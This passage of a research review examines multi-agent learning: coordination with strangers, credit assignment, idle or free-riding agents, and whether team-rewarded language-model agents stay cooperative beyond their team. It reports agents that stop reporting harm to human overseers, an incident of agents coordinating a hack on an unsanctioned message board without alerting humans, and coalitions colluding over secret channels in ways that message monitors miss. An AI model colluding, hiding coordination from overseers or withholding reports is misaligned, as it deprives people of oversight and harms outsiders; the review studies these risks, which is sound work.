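Self-play agents avoided the penalty for pressing the button by inventing codes, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. When paired with strangers, they often stopped moving or kept delivering the wrong dish. None of the methods came close to the self-play scores in the first two kitchens.

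*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer et al., 2026) gives strangers something to coordinate on while they play. It adds a signal to Other-Play that shows each agent which parts of the scene its partner's network is attending to, and the agent learns to attend to the same objects. In a card game like the one with ten equal levers, two players must choose the same card out of five, and the signal lets strangers converge on a card that neither had favoured in advance. The method had the highest cross-play scores of those compared in the card game, a foraging game and the simple Demo Cook kitchen. However, it requires a partner whose attention the agent can read, and people and most other programs don't provide that information.

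### Varying the partners and the surroundings

Fictitious Co-Play is one of several methods that train an agent with many kinds of partner. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes another, CoMeDi, which builds a set of partners with deliberately different conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, people scored higher with the CoMeDi agent than with an expert human partner. But an agent trained with many partners in one kitchen may still be useless in another.

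Jha, Carvalho and colleagues varied the kitchen instead. Their agents trained only by self-play, but in a new, randomly generated layout each time, so a convention tied to one location, such as always using the upper pot, stops earning reward. The researchers first tried this in a game where two agents must go to different green squares. Self-play in one layout produced rules such as "red goes up, blue goes down", which fail with a partner that learned the opposite. Agents trained on varied layouts scored 0.931 with strangers in a layout they had never seen, compared with 0.955 for an ideal partner.

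In Overcooked, agents trained on varied layouts had better cross-play in the five standard kitchens than agents that had trained in those kitchens, including ones trained with Fictitious Co-Play. In 100 new kitchens, two leading single-kitchen methods scored zero. When 80 people played with the agents in two of the standard kitchens, the agents trained on varied layouts scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play agents but lower than E3T agents, which had trained in the test kitchens. The varied-layout agents collided with people least, and people rated them the most adaptable and the least frustrating.

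Varying the surroundings does not remove every convention. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a game with two goals, where both players must go to the same one. A rule such as "meet at the goal on the left" would work wherever the goals were, so varying the layout would not discourage it. Agents trained with Jha, Carvalho and colleagues' method did well in new layouts with familiar partners, but their scores dropped with unfamiliar partners.

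Zhang and colleagues therefore combined the two kinds of variety. They trained a population of agents across many layouts, then trained a new agent with that population, also across many layouts. The new agent had to predict what would happen next in the game, which it could do well only by anticipating its partner. With new partners in new layouts, it scored about twice as much as the agents trained on varied layouts alone. In a test with 73 people, it also scored highest of six methods in two Overcooked kitchens it had not seen in training.

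### What cross-play can reveal about goals

In the lever game, two strangers that both wanted the highest total would know they should pull the same lever, but not which one. A failure in cross-play shows that agents lack a common way to coordinate, but they may still have the same goal.

A failure is more informative if it continues after feedback. Suppose an agent that learned to pull the third lever plays 20 rounds with a partner that always pulls the seventh. If the agent wanted a high total reward and could see what its partner was doing, it would soon switch to the seventh. If it kept pulling the third, that would be evidence of a convention, but a tester would still have to check whether it could learn from its partner's moves, since an agent trained only on single rounds would never have needed to.

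Good cross-play is not evidence of a prosocial goal either, because a selfish agent has just as much reason to coordinate with strangers when they all receive the same reward. The methods that improved cross-play in Hanabi also did not change the game's reward. Other-Play changed the labels that agents saw, and Forkel and colleagues changed the bonus for randomness. Raising this bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 probably made the agents rely less on codes that strangers could not read, rather than making them care about strangers.

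Similarly, agents that step out of people's way in a kitchen could have learned to do so out of habit rather than consideration, because avoiding collisions earns reward in almost any layout. An agent can also adapt to many partners without helping them with what they want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who wants to make tomato soup. An agent trained with Fictitious Co-Play spoiled the soup by adding onions. Its training partners had worked in different ways, but they had all tried to maximise the same reward. The mixed soup earned no reward, so even an agent that pursued only reward should have used tomatoes.

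To find out whether an agent has a prosocial goal, a tester would have to give the players different payoffs. Suppose matching on one lever gives each player 2 points, while matching on another gives the agent 1 and its partner 5. The agent chooses first, and the partner sees the choice and copies it. An agent that understands the payoffs will choose the first lever if it is selfish and the second if it wants the highest total. An agent following a convention will pull whichever lever it learned to pull in training.

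## Why do agents that share a reward leave work to their partners?

Agents that share a reward need not be selfish to leave work to their partners. They do so for two main reasons. The reward may not reflect what each agent contributed, so some agents never learn to do their part. Work may also subtract from the reward, in which case the group can earn the most when only some of its members do it. That arrangement suits partners who trained together, but it fails when an agent that learned to leave the work to others is paired with another that learned the same.

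### Noise from teammates

Many of these agents learn by policy gradient methods, which make an action more likely the better the return that followed it. With a team reward, the update to agent $i$'s parameters $\theta_i$ is

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, Q(s_t, a^i_t, a^{-i}_t)\, \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a^i_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $Q$ is the team's expected return after agent $i$ takes action $a^i$ and its teammates take $a^{-i}$. The last factor is the change in parameters that would make $a^i$ more likely. Because $Q$ also depends on the teammates' actions, agent $i$ can get credit for what its teammates did.

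Suppose each agent adds 1 to the team's reward by working, and an agent's teammates each work half the time at random. One teammate gives the reward a standard deviation of 0.5. Nine teammates give it a standard deviation of 1.5, which is more than the agent adds by working. An agent in a team of ten therefore needs nine times as many episodes as an agent in a pair to measure the effect of its own work equally well. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021) prove in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that the extra variance grows at most linearly with the number of agents.

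This noise averages out, so by itself it slows learning without favouring idleness. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, describe a "lazy agent" problem that does favour idleness. In their example, two football players train on the number of goals their team scores, and one becomes the better shot. The team usually does worse when the weaker player shoots, so that player learns to stop shooting and never improves. The researchers saw this problem when a single learner controlled two agents in a maze, and one agent did the task while the other stayed inactive.

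More accurate credit might not help the weaker player. Its shots lower the score until it has practised, so an exact measure of its contribution would also discourage it from shooting.

### Difference rewards and value decomposition

One classic way to reduce the noise is to give each agent a difference reward, which is the team's reward minus what the team would have earned without that agent's contribution:

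$$D_i = R - R_{-i}$$

In the example with nine teammates, their contributions cancel, leaving the agent a reward of 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. $R_{-i}$ is hard to find because the designer must know or simulate what would have happened without the agent's contribution. Sunehag and colleagues note that this can make the method impractical.

A related method, COMA, holds the teammates' actions fixed and estimates the team's average return over the actions the agent might have taken. It then subtracts this average from the estimated return for the action the agent took. Because the average doesn't depend on which action the agent chose, subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged. Kuba and colleagues show that COMA reduces the noise from the agent's teammates but not the noise from its own exploration. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026)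 applies the idea to language models and gives a condition under which subtracting $R_{-i}$ makes updates less noisy than a plain shared reward does.

Sunehag and colleagues proposed value decomposition, which learns how to divide the credit from the team reward alone. It approximates the team's expected return as a sum with one part for each agent:

$$Q(h, a) \approx \sum_{i} \tilde{Q}_i(h^i, a^i)$$

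Each part $\tilde{Q}_i$ depends only on agent $i$'s observations, $h^i$, and its action, $a^i$. Training adjusts the parts together until their sum predicts the team's return. If a teammate collects a reward out of agent $i$'s sight, agent $i$'s observations don't help predict it, so training tends to credit the reward to the teammate's part. After training, each agent picks the action that maximises its own part.

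In two-player mazes where agents saw only a small area around them, value decomposition did much better than a single central learner or agents that learned separately from the team reward. It did better still when the agents shared a network, which lets each use what the other has learned. However, value decomposition represents the team's value as a sum of the agents' individual values, and a sum cannot exactly represent a task where one worker is enough and a second adds nothing.

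Later results weakened the case for such methods. Zarov and colleagues point out that PPO, a standard policy gradient method, matched counterfactual baselines and value decomposition on the same StarCraft tests using only the team reward. But the agents in that comparison shared a network, which may itself have kept them from leaving work to their partners. Kuba and colleagues also improved PPO's results on StarCraft by subtracting a better baseline, so the noise was still hurting performance. We also can't tell from a team's score whether every member worked.

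### When one worker is enough

Agents can also idle because work carries a penalty. In a game that Qu and colleagues analyse, two agents each receive a benefit of 1 if at least one of them works, and any agent that works loses 0.4.

| | Partner works | Partner idles |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent works** | 0.6 each (total 1.2) | agent 0.6, partner 1 (total 1.6) |
| **Agent idles** | agent 1, partner 0.6 (total 1.6) | 0 each (total 0) |

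Idling beside a reliable worker is not evidence of selfishness, because a selfish agent and a group maximiser would both do it. If the partner works, the selfish agent idles to avoid losing 0.4, and the group maximiser idles because a second worker would lose the pair 0.4 and add nothing. If the partner idles, both kinds of agent work.

Qu and colleagues give each agent the shared benefit minus its own cost, so their reward is not purely collective. A fully shared reward would be both agents' benefits minus both their costs, but it would still favour having one worker, because that gives the highest total, 1.6.

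A fully shared reward does make a difference when the penalty for working exceeds the worker's own benefit. If the penalty were 1.5, an agent working alone would lose 0.5 while the pair together gained 0.5. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes the same gap between individual and joint benefit for checks that take one agent effort and mostly benefit others.

Suppose many pairs train separately with the original penalty of 0.4 for working, and each ends up with one worker and one idler. If a tester then pairs strangers at random, about a quarter of the pairs contain two idlers and earn nothing, half contain one of each and earn 1.6, and a quarter contain two workers and earn 1.2. The average is 1.1, compared with 1.6 in training. In a cross-play matrix, the failed pairings of idlers produce a checkerboard pattern. Strangers who couldn't tell which of them would work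 would do best if each worked 80% of the time, for an average of 1.28.

The choice of credit rule affects whether agents settle into this split. Under the difference reward, an agent receives 2 for working if its partner idles and 0 if its partner works. Once the cost of working is subtracted, the agent gains by working only when its partner idles. Agents can therefore still settle into the efficient split, which still works poorly between strangers.

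In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose using Shapley values to assign credit in teams of language models. An agent's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the agents could have joined the team. They argue that an agent gets almost no credit for duplicating a teammate's work. In the one-worker game, however, whichever worker joins first adds 2 and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average credit of 1. Because that exceeds the cost of 0.4, both agents would work, and the total would fall to 1.2. The paper is theoretical and leaves experiments to future work.

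### Training for an unreliable partner

Qu and colleagues' own remedy, strategic risk aversion, makes agents prepare for partners who contribute less than expected. Instead of its average payoff with its partner, each agent maximises

$$U_i^{\tau} = \min_{p}\left[\, U_i(x_i, p) + \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}(p, x_{-i}) \right]$$

where $x_i$ is the agent's strategy, $x_{-i}$ is its partner's actual strategy and $p$ is an imagined worse one. The KL term measures how far $p$ departs from the partner's actual strategy. A larger $\tau$ makes departures cheaper, so the agent prepares for a worse partner.

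For example, suppose the partner in the one-worker game works 95% of the time. Idling then has an average payoff of 0.95, compared with 0.6 for working. The adjusted value of idling is about 0.92 with $\tau = 1$ and about 0.30 with $\tau = 10$. The value of working stays at 0.6 because it does not depend on the partner, so the agent idles at $\tau = 1$ and works at $\tau = 10$.

Qu and colleagues prove that, when $\tau$ is large enough, no equilibrium of such a game has a large gap between what the two agents put into work. They define this gap as free-riding, so even an efficient division of labour counts as free-riding. In the one-worker game, two agents that always work are safe with strangers, but they earn 1.2 instead of 1.6.

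In other games, moderate risk aversion helps the agents. Suppose two robots push an object towards a target a distance $\bar{a}$ away, and each is penalized for its own effort. Without risk aversion, each pushes with an average force of $\bar{a}/3$, less than the $0.4\,\bar{a}$ that would be best for the pair, because it ignores the benefit to its partner. Moderate risk aversion raises each robot's average force to $0.4\,\bar{a}$, but too much makes both push too hard.

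To apply the idea to neural networks, the researchers give each agent an adversary that takes the partner's place during training. The adversary tries to lower the agent's reward but is penalized for behaving differently from the real partner. This method, called SRPO, takes about as long to train as ordinary PPO.

### Does it stop free-riding?

The clearest test used a small version of Overcooked. Both agents received a reward of 1 when either picked up an onion and 10 when either delivered one to the pot. Each agent lost 0.2 for every move it made and 2 for a collision. In all 30 training runs with ordinary PPO, one agent learned to avoid moving while the other did the work. When agents from different runs were paired, the matrix of scores showed the checkerboard pattern, and pairs in which both agents avoided moving scored badly. With SRPO, both agents worked, pairs earned more than the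 PPO pairs, and their scores hardly changed with partners they hadn't trained with.

So one worker was not enough to get the best result in this kitchen. An idle agent could also have gained by working, since it would have received a reward of 10 for a delivery and the kitchen is only five squares wide. An agent seems to lose too little by moving for that alone to explain the idleness. The agents may have learned early that moving led to collisions, or they may never have learned to work around each other.

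In Tag, two chasers share a reward of 1 whenever either catches a runner, and Qu and colleagues mention no penalty for moving. The checkerboard still appeared, so it does not require private penalties. Pairs trained with PPO did well together but much worse with new partners or a new runner. SRPO pairs scored slightly lower in training, but their scores barely dropped with unfamiliar agents.

SRPO also lost less than PPO in a simplified four-player Hanabi, but failures there may come from private codes rather than from agents withholding effort.

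In the last experiment, two language models answered school maths problems, read each other's answers and revised their own over two more rounds. The researchers then paired models of different sizes that had trained separately, and counted a problem as solved only if both gave the right final answer. SRPO did better than PPO in all six pairings. The smallest gain was from 60.5% to 62.2%, and the largest was from 71.1% to 84.8%. With an untrained partner, a model with 0.6 billion parameters solved 67.1% of the problems after SRPO training, compared with 58.7% after PPO training.

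The models' first answers, written before they saw each other's, were about as accurate under either method. SRPO therefore seems to have improved how they handled a partner's mistakes. That is useful, but it does not show that the method reduced free-riding, because the models were not penalized for thinking.

### Lazy agents in teams of language models

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found idleness in ReMA, a system that divides a maths problem between two agents. A planning agent decides what to do next and a reasoning agent carries out the steps. They take turns and use the same network with different instructions. Only the final answer earns a reward, and every turn gets the same credit for it.

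The researchers measured a turn's influence by blocking the model's attention to that turn and recording how much its predictions for the next turn changed. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero. It often left its turn blank, or copied or summarised the planner's message, while the planner solved the problem. Accuracy on one set of maths problems fell from 75.0% to 74.4% during training. Instructing the reasoning agent never to give a trivial answer raised accuracy to 75.6%, but the agent's influence stayed below its level before training.

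Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the training formula, which divides each conversation's effect on the model by its number of turns to avoid favouring long conversations. If a two-turn and a four-turn conversation both succeed, each turn counts for a half in the first and a quarter in the second. Training therefore reinforces turns in short conversations more strongly, including the blank or trivial replies that tend to occur in them.

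They add that when two conversations both fail, training penalises the shorter one less. But the division should do the opposite, since it makes the penalty on each turn larger in a shorter failed conversation. The formula therefore favours brevity only among successful conversations, and the overall effect depends on how often the team succeeds.

Their remedy, Dr. MAMR, removes the division and gives extra credit to turns that influence what follows. Because one conversation is weak evidence of a turn's influence, the method averages influence over similar turns from different attempts. It also trains the reasoning agent to discard misleading earlier work and start again. The table shows average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks.

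| Method | 7-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Two roles, no training | 50.2% | 55.4% |
| Two roles, ReMA | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| One agent, trained alone | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Two roles, Dr. MAMR | 58.4% | 62.5% |

A single trained agent did better than the pair trained with ReMA, but the pair trained with Dr. MAMR did better than the single agent, and both roles gained influence during training. Restoring the division by turns lowered the smaller model's accuracy on a set of olympiad problems from 52.3% to 47.9%, and removing the credit for influence instead lowered it to 45.3%. Credit this detailed is still rare. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) catalogued 84 works and found only two with training signals for individual messages.

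Selfishness is a poor explanation for ReMA's idle agent, which was not penalized for writing, received the same reward as the planner and was the same network. The network could still be idle in one role because its instructions specified which role it was playing.

### Charging the whole team for effort

A designer who wants to discourage wasted effort can charge the team instead of the individual. In s³, Jha and colleagues give every agent the reward

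$$R = S\left(1 - \lambda \min\left(1, \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\tau_i|}{N L}\right)\right)$$

where $S$ is 1 if any agent finds the answer and 0 otherwise, $|\tau_i|$ is the number of tokens (pieces of text) that agent $i$ writes, and $L$ is each agent's limit. With their setting of $\lambda = 0.25$, a successful team earns 0.875 if it uses half its allowance and 0.75 if it uses all of it. A failed team earns nothing however little it writes, so giving up early is never a way to save. An agent that writes less saves the same amount for everyone, which removes the private advantage of leaving work to others.

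The reward can still favour idleness when extra agents add little to the chance of success. Suppose any one of four agents can solve a problem alone, and each agent that tries uses its full allowance. If a lone agent succeeds 95% of the time, the team earns about 0.89 on average when one agent tries and 0.75 when all four do. If a lone agent succeeds only half the time, the team earns more when all four try, about 0.70 compared with 0.47.

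In the task where each agent holds a private number and the team needs the full list, every agent has to send its number. Early in training, about half the teams included an agent that never did. By the end, in about 80% of teams, each agent broadcast once. Teams with the shared reward solved 93% of the problems, compared with 13% for teams whose members were each rewarded only for their own answer. With individual rewards, more and more agents waited to read the others' numbers first, and many never sent their own.

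The shared reward produced this result without any estimate of each agent's contribution. The researchers compared eight attempts at each problem and gave every token in an attempt the same credit. When an agent withheld its number, the whole team usually failed, so comparing attempts revealed the effect of withholding it. In ReMA, by contrast, the planner could often solve the problem without help. The experiments used small models and one training run per condition, so the exact figures may not replicate.

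### Telling the causes apart

The one-worker game suggests a way to test why an agent is idle. The table assumes the agent can do the work and can see whether its partner is working.

| Situation | Group maximiser | Selfish agent | Agent with a fixed idle role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner works, cost 0.4 | Idles | Idles | Idles |
| Partner idles, cost 0.4 | Works | Works | Idles |
| Partner idles, cost 1.5 | Works | Idles | Idles |

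The first row is the usual training situation, where all three agents look the same. An agent that starts working when its partner stops was dividing the labour sensibly, and raising the cost then shows whose payoff it takes into account. An agent that stays idle at the low cost may have learned a fixed role, or it may never have learned the job. Brief training with an idle partner, as in the earlier test for competence, would help distinguish these two explanations.

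The Overcooked idlers failed the test in the second row. When two of them were paired, either could have earned a reward for both by delivering an onion, so even a selfish agent had reason to deliver one. They had trained only with a partner that worked and may not have recognised that the new one would not, but their idleness looks more like a fixed role or a gap in their skills than a preference for their own payoff. In each of Wei and colleagues' Clean Up pairs, only one agent cleaned. This was also inefficient, since pairs that shared the cleaning earned far more.

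The silent agents in s³ are more plausible examples of selfishness, because they withheld information when sharing it did not increase their own reward. In a second task, agents searched a maze for an exit that any of them could find alone. Agents with individual rewards did about as well as those with a shared reward, since teammates' reports helped each agent reach the exit. But the agents had trained separately on each task, so their silence may have been a habit that the reward produced rather than a choice they would reconsider if sharing began to increase their reward.

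In the same maze, agents with the shared reward often left a branch alone because a teammate had claimed it. A tester could check whether this was a sensible division of labour by having a teammate claim the branch containing the exit and then stop responding. An agent tracking what the team needed would search that branch once it had ruled out the others.

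## Do teams trained on a collective reward cooperate beyond the team, or collude?

A collective reward adds up only the payoffs its designer chooses to include. If an outsider's payoff is left out, harming that outsider doesn't change the reward, so agents may learn to help their teammates and ignore everyone else. The most direct evidence comes from Avalon-M1, a language model trained to work in teams on a shared reward. Its agents offered their teammates more help as training went on. In safety tests, they almost always refused to take part in serious harm, but in two of three scenarios they nearly stopped reporting it to humans.

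### Whose payoffs the reward includes

Suppose two teammates can take an action that gives each of them 2 points and takes 6 from an outsider. The team gains 4, but the three parties together lose 2. A reward based on the team's total favours the action. An agent that sincerely aims to benefit its team would also take it, but one that aims to benefit everyone would not. If the designer adds the outsider's payoff to the sum with a weight of $w$, the action changes the reward by $4 - 6w$, so training discourages it only if $w$ is above 2/3.

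An agent can also belong to a team within a larger group. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, write such an agent's reward as a weighted average:

$$R_i^{\text{cr}} = \psi R_i + \phi\, \bar R_{\text{team}} + \omega\, \bar R_{\text{all}}$$

The weights $\psi$, $\phi$ and $\omega$ add up to 1, and the last two terms are the mean rewards of the agent's team and of all the agents. In the example, each teammate's own reward and the team's mean are both 2, while the mean for all three parties is −2/3, so the teammates gain by acting only if $\omega$ is below 3/4. Even when $\omega$ is 1, the weighted reward leaves out people who receive no reward in the game, such as the future users of a product the agents are building.

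Agents rewarded only for their team's results can still learn to cooperate with outsiders. *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (2022) divided 30 agents into five teams of six and gave each agent its team's mean reward. Random pairs played a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowered an agent's payoff by 1 and gave its partner a benefit. Each agent knew its partner's team. The agents learned to cooperate with teammates almost immediately. They defected against outsiders when the benefit was 2, but learned to cooperate with them when it was 5.

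Helping an outsider lost the team 1 point and gained it nothing in that round, so the reward for a single round does not explain this help. The agents may have kept helping because other teams learned to return it. They may also have failed to detect the loss, since defecting on an outsider raised an agent's team reward by only a sixth of a point, and larger benefits made that reward noisier.

Narrow rewards even did better in Clean Up, where six agents earned more in total as two teams of three or three teams of two than as a single team. In the single team, four agents usually cleaned and two picked apples, whereas only two of the six cleaned when they were split into smaller teams. But a clean river helps every team, so the teams had little opportunity to gain at one another's expense in this game. In the version with three teams, one team had to rely on the other two to clean.

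All these agents had trained alongside the other teams. Hughes and colleagues argued in 2018 that training on a group reward would not easily generalise to problems that mix cooperation and competition. To test this, researchers have to put the agents into games they did not train on.

### How Avalon-M1 learned to work in teams

Zarov and colleagues did this in November 2026 with Avalon-M1-Mini, a model with 120 billion parameters that works as an organisation of agents. One agent acts as chief executive, reads the task and hires up to eight specialists, such as a data engineer or a tester. All the agents run on the same network and differ only in their instructions and in what they have read and done. They share files and a message board, and each can read a full record of any teammate's work.

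Training covered 147 environments, including software projects, scientific problems, financial trading and games. For most tasks, the researchers compared 16 attempts by the total reward that all the agents in each attempt collected. If an attempt's total was above the group's average, training reinforced everything its agents had written. This shared measure of success, called the common advantage, did not assign credit to individual agents, yet the model's average score on 16 benchmarks it had not trained on rose from 46.3% to 51.8% over 200 training steps.

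The reward combined a shared task score with penalties for organisations that hired fewer specialists than they were allowed and for faulty uses of software tools. The researchers also stopped each attempt at a time limit, which rose during training from two hours to just over five, so that agents would benefit from working in parallel. In about a fifth of attempts, one agent worked alone.

Among runs with at least two specialists, the share in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from about 10% early in training to about 60% by the end. In a task about betting on American football, for example, a specialist noticed that a teammate's model was missing from the shared files, asked how it was going and offered to help. Some of the increase may reflect the rising time limit, because longer runs give agents more chances to help. The time limit is a less likely explanation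 for the rise in peer review, from 40% to 67% of runs, because the amount of text that agents wrote and read for reviews per hour also tripled.

A collective reward should make agents help their teammates more, but we cannot tell from this whether they would help anyone whose success earned them no reward.

### Games outside the training tasks

Zarov and colleagues then tested the model at ten points in training (checkpoints) on games it had not been trained on. The table shows how its behaviour changed.

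| Game and measure | Earlier checkpoints | Later checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods: share of tokens contributed | 49% at step 50, 81% at step 100 | 31% at step 150, 51% at step 200 |
| Public goods with punishment: share contributed | 94–97% | 94–97% |
| Stag hunt: share choosing stag | 98% | 56% |
| Two rival groups: share spent against the other group | 56% at step 50 | about 2% at steps 150–165, 10–12% at steps 180–200 |
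| Shared fishery: catch requested, relative to the sustainable quota | 1.00–1.06 | 1.00–1.06 |
| Self-sacrifice: unnecessary deaths per run | 0.73 at step 50 | 0.20 at step 200 |

An agent maximising the group's total in the public goods game would contribute everything in every round, since each contribution raises that total. Avalon-M1's agents started generously at every checkpoint, but from step 150 onwards their giving tended to collapse during the game. In 71% of those runs nobody contributed in the final round, compared with 23% at step 100. This pattern fits conditional cooperators responding to others giving less, but it also fits selfish players anticipating the end of the game.

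The agents gave about as much at step 200 as at step 50, so the results do not show a steady trend towards selfishness. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed high throughout, which could happen even among selfish players.

In the stag hunt, the decline was steadier. Eight agents played three rounds, and a round succeeded only if at least six chose stag. The average number of successful rounds fell from 2.97 to 1.47. In a game recorded at step 180, only four agents chose stag in the first round. Two of the agents then reasoned that too few others were likely to join them and chose hare, which guaranteed 4 tokens.

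The agents' written reasoning did not become more openly selfish during training, but the share of agents who mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff rose from 84% to nearly all. An agent trying to maximise the group's payoff will also hunt hare if it doubts its partners will cooperate, so the decline does not show that the agents cared less about the group. However, practice in working as a team evidently did not make them more confident that others would cooperate in a new game.

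The game with two rival groups comes closest to testing whether cooperation extends beyond the team. Its eight agents could keep their tokens, give them to their own team, spend them against the other team, or put them in a pool that benefited everybody. Spending against the other team fell sharply. The agents mostly kept the tokens they no longer spent on attacks and gave some to their own team. The share they kept rose from 20% to about half. The common pool never received more than 1%, so the agents became less hostile to the other team but not more generous to it.

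The hostility at step 50 may not have come from the shared reward. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models can favour their own group when a prompt sets up an "us" and a "them". Avalon-M1's earliest checkpoint came after 50 steps of training, so we can't tell how the model would have played before training.

In the fishery, the agents asked for roughly the quota they had been told was sustainable, and they never exhausted the stock. This may show only that they followed a stated rule. In the self-sacrifice game, a crew of eight had enough air for six. Early in training, too many agents often left, but this became rarer. At step 200, however, in two of 30 runs, the crew drew lots, most of those chosen declined to go, and the air ran out.

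Zarov and colleagues conclude that the agents became neither simply selfish nor simply collective-minded. The agents kept cooperating where someone enforced cooperation or the game rewarded it, but cooperated less where it depended on trust. This is some evidence against a general goal of benefiting whatever group the agent is in. An agent with that goal would have kept contributing in the public goods game, provided it understood the payoffs, but these agents' contributions collapsed.

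### Refusing harm but not reporting it

The researchers based three further tests on a real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, and none of them alerted a human. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident on site and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

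In the first test, a team of agents could take control from a committee of humans or report its concerns to an independent inspector. In the second, engineers came under pressure to sign a doctored safety report on a dangerous product, and could tell the regulator. In the third, planted agents urged the others to join a cyberattack to get credit for a task nobody could solve. The others could alert the team running the evaluation.

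| Scenario | Took part in the harm | Reported at step 50 | Lowest rate of reporting | Reported at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control | No agent | 100% of runs | At most 7%, from step 100 | At most 7% |
| Unsafe product | At most 1% of engineers | 68% of engineers | 36–38%, at steps 165–170 | 53% |
| Cyberattack | No agent | 77% of runs | 0%, from step 186 | 0% |

The agents' refusals suggest that there are things they would not do for the team's payoff. In the product scenario, agents expected to lose a bonus if they refused to sign, but at least 99% refused at every checkpoint. In the takeover scenario, most agents considered overriding the committee, but none of the 2,400 overrode it.

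When the agents stayed silent, at least one of them had usually noticed the problem. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluation team in 97% or more of runs up to step 180, even though reports had almost disappeared by step 150. That share fell to 70% at step 200.

Zarov and colleagues call this pattern insularity. They suggest it arose because contacting outsiders never earned reward in training, but they did not test this explanation. It also does not fully explain the product scenario, where reporting recovered to 68% by step 190 before falling to 53%, and the net change since step 50 was not statistically significant. If the lack of reward was suppressing reports, some other influence must have offset it there.

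Even if the explanation is right, sharing the reward may not matter. A single agent trained on its own score would also earn nothing by writing to a regulator, and with a time limit it would lose working time. To isolate the effect of sharing the reward, the researchers would have needed to train a single agent on the same tasks with the same amount of computation and then run the same tests, but they lacked the computing power.

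Working in a team can itself change how models behave. In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put seven language models in a simulated insider-trading scenario. Misaligned actions rose from 35.4% of runs with single agents to 68.2% with teams, and persistent deception rose from 31.0% to 62.2%. This comparison measures the effect of adding agents, not of a collective reward. Having teammates cannot by itself explain the decline in Avalon-M1's reporting, though, because the agents faced the scenarios in teams at every checkpoint.

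The figures for each checkpoint come from 30 runs. If an event never occurs in 30 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 11%. That is far below the 77% of runs with a report at step 50, so chance in the test runs can't plausibly explain the decline. But the checkpoints all come from one training run, and a second training run might turn out differently. The last three checkpoints of the cyberattack test are also harder to compare with the rest, because the planted agents ran on the model from step 150 up to step 180, and after that on whichever checkpoint was being tested.

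### Measuring collusion as a loss to the group

Avalon-M1's agents mostly refused to join in harm, so these tests say little about how to detect teams that do collude. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, propose a measure based on the objective that the whole group is supposed to serve. Let $F$ be the group's total reward, $x^*$ the actions that agents take in normal operation, and $S$ a coalition of at least two agents. If the coalition switches to actions $\tilde x_S$ while the other agents keep to their baseline actions $\bar x_{-S}$, it is collusive to degree $\Delta$ when

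$$F(x^*) - F(\tilde x_S, \bar x_{-S}) \ge \Delta$$

In the example with two teammates and an outsider, suppose everyone normally gets 0. If the intended objective includes all three parties, the teammates' action lowers it by 2, so they are collusive for any $\Delta$ up to 2. If the objective includes only the teammates, the same action raises it by 4, so they are not collusive by this measure. An auditor therefore has to decide whose payoffs count before applying the measure, just as the designer of the reward does.

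A coalition can also enrich itself at other agents' expense without changing the total. To detect this, Nakamura and colleagues calculate each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own action. Their measure, the coalition advantage, is the outsiders' average regret minus the members' average regret. If each member could have earned 1 more and each outsider 3 more, the coalition advantage is 2. Separately, a language model rates the agents' messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

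The researchers applied these measures to simulated hospitals, software teams and meeting schedules. They opened a secret channel between two agents instructed only to serve the group, and compared the results with runs in which all messages were public. In a second version, they told the pair to maximise its own joint reward. They tested 19 language models.

| Change after opening a secret channel | Pair told to serve the group | Pair told to maximise its own reward |
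|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage increased | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Collusion rating of messages rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

Nakamura and colleagues describe the first column as unprompted collusion. The count of 11 is weak evidence on its own, because even if the channel had no effect, the advantage would rise by chance in about half the models. Under the same assumption, a count of 15 or more would occur less than 1% of the time, so the effect of the selfish instructions is much clearer.

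The secret channel also gave the pair more opportunity to talk, and agents that talk more may simply coordinate better. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent in a pair with ordinary instructions told its partner which job it was taking and suggested that they avoid duplicating each other's work. A pair told to look after itself instead planned to nudge the other agents into doing the heavy work.

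Agents' messages were a poor guide to their actions. Models whose collusion ratings rose more had, if anything, slightly smaller rises in coalition advantage. Some agents planned to collude but then chose harmless actions, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". A monitor that checks only messages would wrongly flag these agents. It would also miss others that gained an advantage without sending suspicious messages.

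In the hospital, a coalition that included the agent controlling shared supplies usually got ahead of the agents outside it. The group's overall loss stayed at the level seen without collusion, so an auditor watching only that loss would have missed the collusion. Coalitions of ordinary departments had less success because they had fewer ways to influence the outcome.

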